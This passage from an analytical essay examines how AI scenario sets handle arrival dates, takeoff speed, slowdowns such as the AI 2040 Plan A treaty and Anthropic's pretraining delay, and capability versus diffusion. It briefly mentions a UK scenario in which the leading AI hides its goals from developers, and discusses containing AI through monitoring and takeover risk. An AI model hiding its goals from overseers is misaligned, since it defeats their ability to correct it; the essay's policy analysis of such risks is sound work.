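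The arrival date is also evidence about AI itself. If AI research is fully automated by 2028, it was easier to automate than many experts thought, and the next steps may be easier too. An early arrival therefore makes a fast takeoff more likely, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model. A writer who moves the date earlier can leave everything else unchanged, which ignores this link, or also speed up the takeoff, which means the scenario no longer isolates the effect of the date. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the writer made.

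### One policy question in 2028 and in 2040

A writer can find out which conclusions depend on the arrival date by changing it and working through the same question again. Suppose in January 2027 American officials want to be able to stop anyone from training an AI they judge too dangerous. They compare six proposals in two scenarios, one where AI research is fully automated in June 2028 and one where this happens in June 2040. Superintelligence follows nine months later in both, so only the arrival date differs.

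| Proposal | Arrival in June 2028 | Arrival in June 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement with today's leading companies | Probably covers the developer that matters | May cover companies that no longer lead |
| Fixed legal limit on training compute | Somewhat out of date | Useless unless revised many times |
| Chips that report large training runs | Too few in use | Could be in most American-designed chips |
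| Treaty with China | Valuable, but hard to finish in time | Probably essential |
| Inspecting AI that companies use internally | Needed | Needed |
| Legal power to halt training, passed in advance | Needed | Needed |

The compute limit shows how far a conclusion can shift. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did up to 2023, developers in June 2028 could match a model from January 2027 with about a quarter of the computing power. By June 2040 they would need about a millionth. The trend is unlikely to hold that steadily for that long, but a limit written in 2027 would clearly need to be revised before 2040.

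Reporting chips, by contrast, will not be ready by 2028, because engineers must design the safeguards, the government must require them, and the new chips then take years to replace those already in data centres. By 2040 they could be standard, though China may by then be making advanced chips without the safeguards. That possibility is partly why a treaty matters more in the 2040 case.

Only the last two proposals are needed for both arrival dates, 2028 and 2040. In either case, a company can use an AI internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do, so officials could start work on inspection without first settling when AI will arrive.

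The case for passing the halting power in advance is less secure. It holds in 2040 because the officials assumed a nine-month takeoff, which is too short to draft and pass a law once the danger is obvious. If a later arrival brings a slower takeoff, as Forethought expects, Congress might have several years to act after the milestone. The officials therefore can't conclude that the case holds whatever the arrival date, but they should still pass the law early because they don't know how fast the takeoff will be.

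### Supposing a date and believing it

A researcher can assume arrival in 2028 while thinking it unlikely, just as a school can hold a fire drill on Tuesday without expecting a fire that day. The conclusion then describes what would help if AI arrived in 2028 and leaves open whether it will.

Readers overlook the condition for several reasons, and the writing is often one of them. Karnofsky warned that he would use the present tense and fewer caveats than usual in describing his nearcast. He would write that "the alignment problem is difficult" when he meant that it was difficult in the future he found easiest to picture. This makes the essay clearer, but anyone who quotes that sentence alone turns a supposition into a confident claim. The same would happen if a headline gave Threshold 2030's 40% unemployment figure without mentioning that it is conditional on the third level of capability.

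A year in a title makes the mistake more likely. Ord complains that many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. He thinks most people feel entitled to complain if the event hasn't happened by the named year, even if the writer meant that year as a midpoint. He fears that if 2027 passes without incident, the public will dismiss everyone who warned about AI. Some of this confusion comes from *AI 2027* itself, because it is partly a forecast, which a nearcast needn't be.

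The opposite mistake is to reject a conditional conclusion because the assumed date seems unlikely. Someone who gives arrival by 2028 only a 10% chance can still learn from a study that assumes it. Writers can discourage both mistakes by stating the condition in the conclusion itself ("if AI research is automated by 2028, inspectors will need access to internal models") and giving their own probability for the date separately.

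### Planning for early or late arrival

Once people have worked out what would help for each arrival date, they still have to divide their time and money between the dates. The usual case for prioritising early arrival is that mistakes would be harder to correct. If AI arrives in 2028, there won't be time to replace a failed safety programme, but if it arrives in 2040, there may be time for several attempts. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2028, so each one matters more. It is also easier to prepare for an early date and adjust if AI arrives late than to do the reverse.

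Forethought accepts much of this but points out that the value of reducing takeover risk also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. Its two authors estimated that, if a takeover is avoided, the future would be worth 30–50% more after arrival in 2035 than in 2027. Their main worry about 2027 was that a handful of people might seize power during a fast takeoff. By their estimate, cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

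The authors think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably meet that standard. Funders may not, because a short deadline makes it hard to spend large sums well. The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed these numbers enough to put the early date ahead.

The case against concentrating on early arrival is that some of the best work takes years to produce results. Examples include founding a research field, training students and rising through a government department. Money and people can also grow in the meantime. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six.

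Ord uses the example of a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the probability. At 70%, the book would keep only 30% of its value and would have to do more than three times as much good. Some forecasters do put the chance much higher than one in five. Ord cites Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which falls within the five years.

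Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society prepare too little for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may already plan too heavily around it. On LessWrong, a reader of *Broad Timelines* agreed that plans should allow for a wide range of dates but still thought most people should focus on the early ones. These positions are closer than they sound, because one person usually has to choose a single project, while a government or a large funder can pay for projects suited to early arrival and others suited to later arrival.

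Another reader doubted that plans for early arrival are harmless if AI comes late. In this reader's view, Anthropic and others reason that powerful AI may be coming soon, so careful people should be at the forefront and must build more capable AI to get there. If that speeds up the whole field, the planners have helped bring about the early date they assumed.

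## Scenarios in which policy changes the pace

If preparing for an early date can bring that date forward, the pace of AI partly depends on what people decide to do. In most scenario sets, however, the writer picks a rate of progress, and the ministers and companies in the story react to it without changing it. This works for testing whether a retraining course would finish in time, but not for testing a treaty to slow AI down, because the treaty is supposed to change the rate.

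A scenario writer who wants the pace of AI progress to depend on decisions needs to estimate how fast AI would advance if nobody intervened and how much each decision would change that. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does this for one company's decision. *AI 2040: Plan A* does it for the decisions of two governments over more than a decade.

### How *AI 2040* delays superintelligence

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if companies had kept developing AI as fast as they could. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that 2030 was the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that he himself expected superintelligence sooner. The team also wanted its scenarios to have different default years, because it was unsure of the date and had already used 2027.

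In the Plan A scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner proposes a joint system of regulation to China. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how it could. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can send inspectors and restrict sales to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would help inspectors find many of the others. The scenario team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

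The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would be ready in one or two years. In their write-up of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

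Once the governments can see how the chips are used, they set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies still train and sell AI below the ceiling, but they have to publish their research, which lets others catch up.

| Period in the story | What holds AI back | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the 2028 election | Very little, apart from a minor transparency law | Companies are approaching automated AI research |
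| After the election | The agreement with China, while inspectors locate the chips | No intelligence explosion |
| Early 2030s | A ceiling that both governments raise in step | Rises towards the level of top human experts |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | A pause | Matches top human experts (TED-AI) |
| 2040 | Nothing, once researchers are confident that AI is safe | Superintelligence |

The plan pauses at TED-AI because guards and monitoring could probably still contain an AI of that level if it turned against people. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The plan allows the pause to continue if they haven't solved it by 2040. Alexander adds that superintelligence follows so soon after the pause only "for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

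*AI 2040* describes a slowdown, but change in the scenario is still rapid. The economy grows by about 85% around 2032, governments later limit growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. AI also reaches the level of top experts about fifteen years before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI, even though the panel's definition of AGI is less demanding. One group's slowed-down scenario is therefore much faster than another group's ordinary forecast, and it would be wrong to classify *AI 2040* as slow because of its title.

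### A recommendation with a forecast inside it

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario assumes that the American government makes good choices, while everyone else behaves as the project expects they really would. The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. So 2030 is a forecast of what happens without a deal, but 2040 is a target, not the team's prediction for superintelligence.

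Kokotajlo put his plan in story form because many plans turn out to be unworkable when someone spells them out year by year. The exercise exposed a weakness in his own plan, in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks that was a mistake, because domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make the deal more likely. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asks for many competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive, because most other plans for advanced AI have never been tested this way.

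### Whether the delay could last

Alexander expects the agreement to collapse eventually. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. He therefore proposes finishing the work within a decade or two.

If the deal collapsed, the world could also end up worse off than if nobody had signed it. Chip factories would have kept running, so the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Altman gave this overhang as a reason for starting early. Plan A's solution is to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". A government seems unlikely to destroy its own most valuable machines just as it stops trusting its rival, so the threat probably works only if each side can destroy the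 other's.

The team calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That is long enough for a delay to 2040, but only by a small margin. If inspectors missed 5%, the project would have over three times the computing power. In either case, it could use everyone else's published research.

Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, inspecting giant data centres will no longer catch everyone who could train one. Alexander thinks preventing this altogether might take authoritarian measures, so he again prefers to finish before it happens. These risks explain why the authors chose a delay of about ten years and not fifty.

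The political objections are harder to answer with calculations. A reader of the launch post pointed out that the plan needs politicians to accept by 2028 that they are in a race with China to superintelligence. The reader also thought a president might take over the AI companies, an option the scenario leaves out. Kokotajlo's preference for starting with domestic regulation partly answers the first point, since voters want regulation for reasons unrelated to China. He also argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

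A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that if AI would only bring some modest inventions, slowing it down would make the world worse for no reason. Scott Alexander had already conceded that he would be "wrong about everything" in that case. People can agree on every detail of a treaty to slow AI and still disagree about whether to sign it, because they expect different rates of progress without it.

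### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but the project admitted that its forecasters hadn't thought much about it and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It decided that from then on its dates would assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. It thought this more informative than guessing how much anyone would slow AI down.

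Forecasts are easier to compare when they all assume that nobody slows AI down. In an invented example, Forecaster A thinks there is a 60% chance that engineers could build an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, and a 25% chance that governments would prevent it, so A reports 45% (0.60 × 0.75). Forecaster B ignores governments and thinks the engineers have a 45% chance. Both report 45%, but A is much more optimistic about the technology. If both assume that nobody slows AI down, A reports 60% and B reports 45%, so readers can see that they disagree about the technology.

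Other forecasters now also state that their dates assume no slowdown. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the model's date for TED-AI, an easier milestone, is February 2029 "absent any pacing". Since neither date allows for a slowdown, the difference must come from their views of the technology. Bodkin's model assumes that AI will be slow to learn which research results are valuable, because that is hard to check.

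A forecast that leaves out policy also gives modellers a baseline. They can run the model with and without a policy, and the difference between the forecast dates is the estimated delay. The AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs partly to make this comparison for limits on computing power.

The British set leaves out less government intervention. The Government Office for Science excludes intervention "from the UK government" so that officials can test their own policies, but other governments still act in its scenarios. The chip shortage in Open Frontier, for example, comes from a geopolitical conflict. This approach suits British officials, whose policies would probably affect how Britain uses AI more than how fast the leading American and Chinese companies improve it. American officials who used the set to test new chip controls would first have to work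 out how much of that shortage their own government had already caused.

### A six-week delay that costs three days

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he revealed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

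The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, and two to three days is the resulting delay in AI becoming dangerous. The second figure is smaller because it depends on all the research done in the meantime, which Anthropic didn't stop. Its researchers can spend those weeks using existing models to find better algorithms, so the delayed run may produce a better model.

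The loss is much shorter than the delay whenever the current model is nearly as useful as the new one. As a simplified example with an invented figure, suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late then sets research back by about 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days.

The six-week delay may still matter for other reasons. It gives Anthropic's security staff more time before there is a new model to steal, and a rival may release a better product first. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay changed less than it seems. Another replied that if such a public delay were a pretence, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

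A shorter delay can achieve more if it applies to every model. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout takeoff would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four, because each model helps build the next and the lost time adds up. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Using the same model as Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

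If the model is roughly right, a scenario writer who moved superintelligence back by six weeks because of the six-week delay would exaggerate the delay's effect at least fourteenfold. To estimate the effect, the writer needs to know what stopped, what carried on, and whether the delay will happen again.

### Counting a slowdown once

A scenario set must state whether its pace already includes people's reactions to AI. Otherwise its users may count the same slowdown twice or not at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is technically possible in 2029 but expects safety laws to delay it by two years, and so publishes 2031. A ministry that starts from 2031 and adds two years for the same laws will get 2033. Another ministry starts from the technical date and writes a scenario in which strict laws pass in 2027 but AGI still arrives in 2029. Its officials may conclude that such laws are useless.

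The statement should specify whose reactions the pace takes into account, as the British office does for its own government. If the set is about slowing AI down, the statement should give the date both with and without the slowdown, as Plan A does with 2030 and 2040.

Even a forecast of the fastest feasible progress reflects some past policies, because forecasters extend trends from years when the United States was already restricting China's access to chips and companies were holding some models back for safety tests. A writer who adds those same restrictions to a scenario as if they were new would count them twice. Anthropic's six-week delay will soon raise the same problem, because a trend line drawn in 2027 will already include it.

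## Pace as the first division of a set or as one axis among several

A scenario set has to combine pace, including any slowdown, with other uncertainties, such as who controls AI, how safe it is and whether countries cooperate. A writer can treat pace as one axis, equal to the others, and build each scenario by picking an outcome on every axis. Or the writer can divide the set by pace first, for example into slow, medium and fast, and vary the other uncertainties within each division.

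In a small set, the two structures give the same result. Two speeds and two levels of safety make four scenarios, however the writer arranges them. The structures differ when there are too many combinations to write up. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 combinations, and the writer has to choose a handful. A writer who treats the axes equally picks from all 32 and may end up with any mix of speeds. A writer who divides by pace first picks separately from the 16 slow combinations and the 16 fast ones, and can make sure each speed gets more than one scenario.

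### Five scenarios out of 32

British officials used equal axes for their first scenario set, which they drew up quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how they grouped 27 uncertainties under five headings. Each heading became an axis between two extreme outcomes, such as gradual improvement and an early form of AGI.

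The team compared each outcome with those on the other axes and threw out combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 to help choose five that were varied and interesting. The team called its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification", and it scored the final scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
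|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

In one of the two scenarios with the most capable AI, anyone can download powerful but unpredictable models, while in the other, a few companies control the best AI, which is fairly safe and in use almost everywhere. Officials could therefore check whether a plan for very capable AI depended on who controlled the AI. They couldn't check a plan for slow progress in this way, because AI Disappoints was the only slow scenario.

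Experts at the workshops also judged that high capability fitted best with controlled access, weak safety and little cooperation, and low capability with open access and weak safety. The final scenarios often depart from these patterns. For example, Unpredictable Advanced AI has open access, and AI Disappoints has controlled access and fairly good safety. The team wanted variety and had removed only the combinations it found especially implausible, so these departures were not necessarily mistakes.

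The access axis was a bigger problem because it included some of the causes of pace. Its "controlled" end combined ownership by large companies with scarce chips and data, while its "open" end combined many small developers with plentiful supplies, so no scenario at either end could have both scarce chips and thriving open models. For the 2026 set, officials moved the limits on chips and data to the capability axis. The Open Frontier scenario now has both, as a conflict cuts the supply of chips and businesses turn to open models that need less computing power.

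### Three trajectories in 2026

The Government Office for Science says its 2026 method is the same, except for a sixth axis, added because it now scores job losses separately from the use of AI. But it groups the new scenarios under three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and lets the other uncertainties vary within them. The scores below come from the scenario headings and in places differ by a point from those in the office's charts and annex.

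| Trajectory | 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Slows | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Continues | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Continues | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Takes off | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

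The two slow scenarios have the same capability score but differ on the other five axes, as do the two middle ones. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, employers automate whole roles and unemployment reaches recession levels. Officials can compare the two to see how much depends on things other than pace. Their timing doesn't match exactly, because AI reaches the shared capability level "by 2030" in Augmented Growth but from 2029 in Transformation Economy. An earlier arrival might explain some of the higher unemployment in Transformation Economy.

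The office changed the scenarios as well as their layout. It rewrote AI "Wild West" as Open Frontier and cut its capability score from 3 to 1 to represent a slowdown. It also merged the two scenarios with the most capable AI into Take-Off. This left the set with two slow scenarios instead of one, and one fast scenario instead of two. The scores aren't strictly comparable between the two sets, because the office measures capability against the AI of the day.

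Users can pick which divisions of a scenario set to use. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability and kept only the three scenarios from the upper two trajectories. It could then concentrate on how the health service would buy, govern and use advanced AI. This saved work, but a health plan that relies on AI improving quickly would never be tested against a slow scenario.

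### Two maps with a pace axis

The Centre for Future Generations and the World Economic Forum both arrange their scenarios on two axes, one of which is pace. On the Centre's map, by Özcan and colleagues, the vertical axis is the speed of AI progress and the horizontal axis is how concentrated the development of the best AI is. They call progress fast if automated research drives rapid growth in capability, and gradual if progress levels off and AI stays more specialised. Development is centralised if one developer dominates and decentralised if several compete.

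Özcan and colleagues warn that neither axis has a precise definition and that the positions on them are approximate. In Big AI, for example, three American companies hold about 85% of the market, which fits neither description of development well.

The map also has no axis for cooperation, so it can't show the main difference between Diplomacy and Arms Race, which are both fast scenarios. In the Centre for Future Generations' account of its method, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year in both scenarios, and AI research becomes automated at the same rate until 2027. Alarming incidents bring governments together in Diplomacy, while in Arms Race the American and Chinese governments each join forces with their own AI companies to beat the other.

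The map simplifies a set that has more axes. The centre reduced 25 factors to the nine yes-or-no questions behind its scenarios. The nine were formally equal, but the pace question, about whether AI research is automated, had more effect than most on how the scenarios were divided. Excluding every combination with an arms race but no automated research removes 128 of the 512. The team also thought that how to align very capable AI was a less important question wherever research wasn't automated. A set that starts with equal axes can therefore end up partly divided by pace, because pace determines which other questions matter.

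The centre tried to choose questions whose answers didn't cause one another, so it left out job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The British office gave job losses their own axis. In its scores, Open Frontier has more job displacement than Augmented Growth, even though its AI is less capable. Those scores are assumptions, so they aren't evidence that such a future is likely, but a set without the axis could easily miss that combination.

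The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a simpler case, with two axes and a scenario for every combination.

| AI advancement | Most workers have the skills for AI | Few workers have them |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

Each pace of AI progress has two scenarios, so a company can see what difference the Forum expects a prepared workforce to make when AI advances fast. Many jobs disappear in both exponential scenarios, but in Supercharged Progress new occupations grow quickly and partly contain the damage, while in The Age of Displacement unemployment spikes. In Stalled Progress, the economy disappoints even though AI improves steadily, unlike in the OECD's similarly named Progress Stalls.

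### Combinations that pace makes unlikely

A grid like the Forum's hides how one axis depends on the other. The same training programme might prepare workers for incremental AI but leave them far behind exponential AI. In The Age of Displacement, workers are unprepared partly because AI moves faster than schools and employers can respond. Supercharged Progress therefore requires a radical redesign of education by 2030, while Co-Pilot Economy requires only that some countries and businesses invested early in training and infrastructure, but the grid gives both scenarios boxes of the same size.

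Readers who treat the boxes of a two-axis grid as equally likely can badly misjudge their probabilities. In an invented example, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and countries cooperate on AI safety in half of the slow futures but only a tenth of the fast ones. The chance of fast progress with cooperation is then 5% (0.5 × 0.1), but a reader who gives each of the four boxes the same chance would put it at 25%.

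The Government Office for Science defines good axes as independent, yet it links capability to all five of its other uncertainties. It expects more capable AI to come with weaker security, less access and less cooperation, partly because safety measures tend to lag and rivals are more likely to race. Better axes could reduce this overlap but probably not remove it, since faster progress leaves less time for almost everything else. A writer can still include an unlikely combination, but should explain how it could come about.

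### One story for the fastest division

Dividing by pace first lets a writer take these links into account, but it can make a tendency look like a rule. In Take-Off, the only British scenario in which AI takes off, the leading AI hides its goals from its developers, the United States and China race each other, and officials dismiss warnings about safety. Readers could easily conclude that fast progress always brings deception and an arms race. In the invented example, a tenth of the fast futures include cooperation, but a set with Take-Off as its only fast story would leave those futures out.

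This also makes policy tests harder to interpret. Suppose a department plans to let AI manage hospital bookings, and the plan works in Transformation Economy but fails in Take-Off. Between the two scenarios, capability rises from 3 to 5 and security falls from 4 to 1. Officials can't tell whether the plan failed because AI was too capable for staff to supervise or because it was deceiving them. If deception was the cause, better safety research might save the plan without slowing AI progress. A second fast scenario with a security score of 4 would help them find out.

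One scenario in the 2023 set, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, had those scores. The office merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI because the two overlapped, although their scores were far apart on access, safety and use. The office explained that a lower safety score fit the old scenario's themes better, so the merger may have lost less than it would appear from the scores. The merger did remove the future in which anyone can download the most capable AI, because the leading developers in Take-Off stop releasing open models.

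The best argument for including only one fast story is that governments have little time to reach an agreement. AI reaches the Take-Off level in 2029, about a year before the scenario ends. In Licensed Utopia, the hopeful ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, countries don't sign their treaty until about 2031.

Another possible defence is that a good outcome would require government action, which the office leaves out of its scenarios. In 2023 it avoided largely favourable scenarios for this reason. But it leaves out only British action, and Augmented Growth is already fairly favourable. In that scenario, dangerous incidents lead to better safety research and shared international standards. Faster progress could cause such incidents sooner, and the office accepts that very capable AI might encourage cooperation as well as a race.

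With a sixth scenario, every trajectory would have two. Departments could write it themselves, because the office also publishes the three trajectories separately for people who want to develop their own scenarios. A department could keep the AI of Take-Off and raise security and cooperation to 4. It would then have to explain how researchers and governments achieved this by 2030, perhaps by setting the first serious incident in 2027, early enough for them to respond.

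## Capability pace or diffusion as the main driver of impact

Giving pace its own division or axis is worthwhile only if much of what readers care about depends on how fast AI improves. Some researchers doubt this because they think AI changes an economy only as fast as employers, regulators and customers let it, and that laboratory breakthroughs do little to hurry them. If they are right, a writer who details three levels of capability and assumes that adoption will follow has focused on the less important factor.

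### Two views of what sets the speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that diffusion is the main driver in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet and to spread about as gradually. Their argument holds, they write, "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it.

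Safety is one reason AI diffuses slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most of which still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have reason to be careful. Epic's sepsis-detection software did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe on the road before it could collect data for the next.

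The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that these examples involve the most cautious users, while the least cautious determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for sepsis, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project thinks AI spreads easily because it resembles a human assistant, so a lawyer who can consult a paralegal already knows roughly how to use it.

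The project's more important argument is that most of the economy can be slow to adopt AI without changing the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company faces little regulation, its staff are good at using AI, and little stops them from using the latest model for research. If that research produces superintelligence, the project expects it to help remove other obstacles, including bureaucracy. The project concedes that adoption is harder in industry, since someone has to build robots and refit factories.

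Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the number of users is very informative. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of influence, because an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is a fair point about influence, but hours of use are a better guide to productivity, which most economic forecasts are about.

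### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They later wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. Before then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually switch to others, and the work that AI can't do limits the overall gain. Both sides also accept that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal.

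Kokotajlo and his co-authors disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether strong AGI can arrive before society has absorbed weaker AI. Kokotajlo's group expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build strong AGI on its own, because doing so will require feedback from real-world use. In their view, diffusion limits capability as well as impact. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

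In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Feedback is probably part of the reason. If capability has to wait for diffusion, a scenario writer can't simply combine fast capability progress from one side with slow adoption from the other.

### Cunningham's claim about growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts by economists of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the gap between such forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

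In 2025 Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, concluded that forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace human services.

Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of American work tasks and that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour savings of 27% on each automated task, he calculated that productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Korinek and Suh instead assumed that AI could do every task within twenty years and got growth of about 18% a year.

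But Acemoglu's 23% is partly an assumption about adoption. If firms automated every task that AI could affect, his gain would be about four times as large, or 3% over the decade. If AI could affect every task but firms still automated only 23% of them, the gain would be five times as large, or about 3.6%. Capability and diffusion therefore matter about equally in this calculation. Even if AI could affect every task and firms automated them all, productivity would rise by only about 15% in ten years, because AI makes each task only somewhat cheaper. This last estimate stretches a method designed for small changes, but it shows that a forecast of 18% a year also depends on a different account of how the economy works, in which companies can multiply AI workers almost at will.

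Other forecasts in Cunningham's collection depend on adoption too. Goldman Sachs noted that past productivity booms started about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that regulation could cut Europe's gains by more than 30%.

### What economists expect from the same AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Cunningham's claim in its survey on the economic effects of AI, which took respondents about eight hours on average. The institute invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. After checking eligibility, it kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. It also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only two of the economists came from the "well-known" group, which included Nobel laureates. The economists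 who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this made little difference.

Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work it was able to do. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI, and household robots can fix the plumbing. A respondent could expect the rapid scenario and still think most offices will change little by 2030.

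The table compares the median economist's overall forecasts with those for the rapid scenario, which economists gave a 14% chance on average. The growth figures are averages for the five years before each date.

| Outcome in the United States | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
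| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
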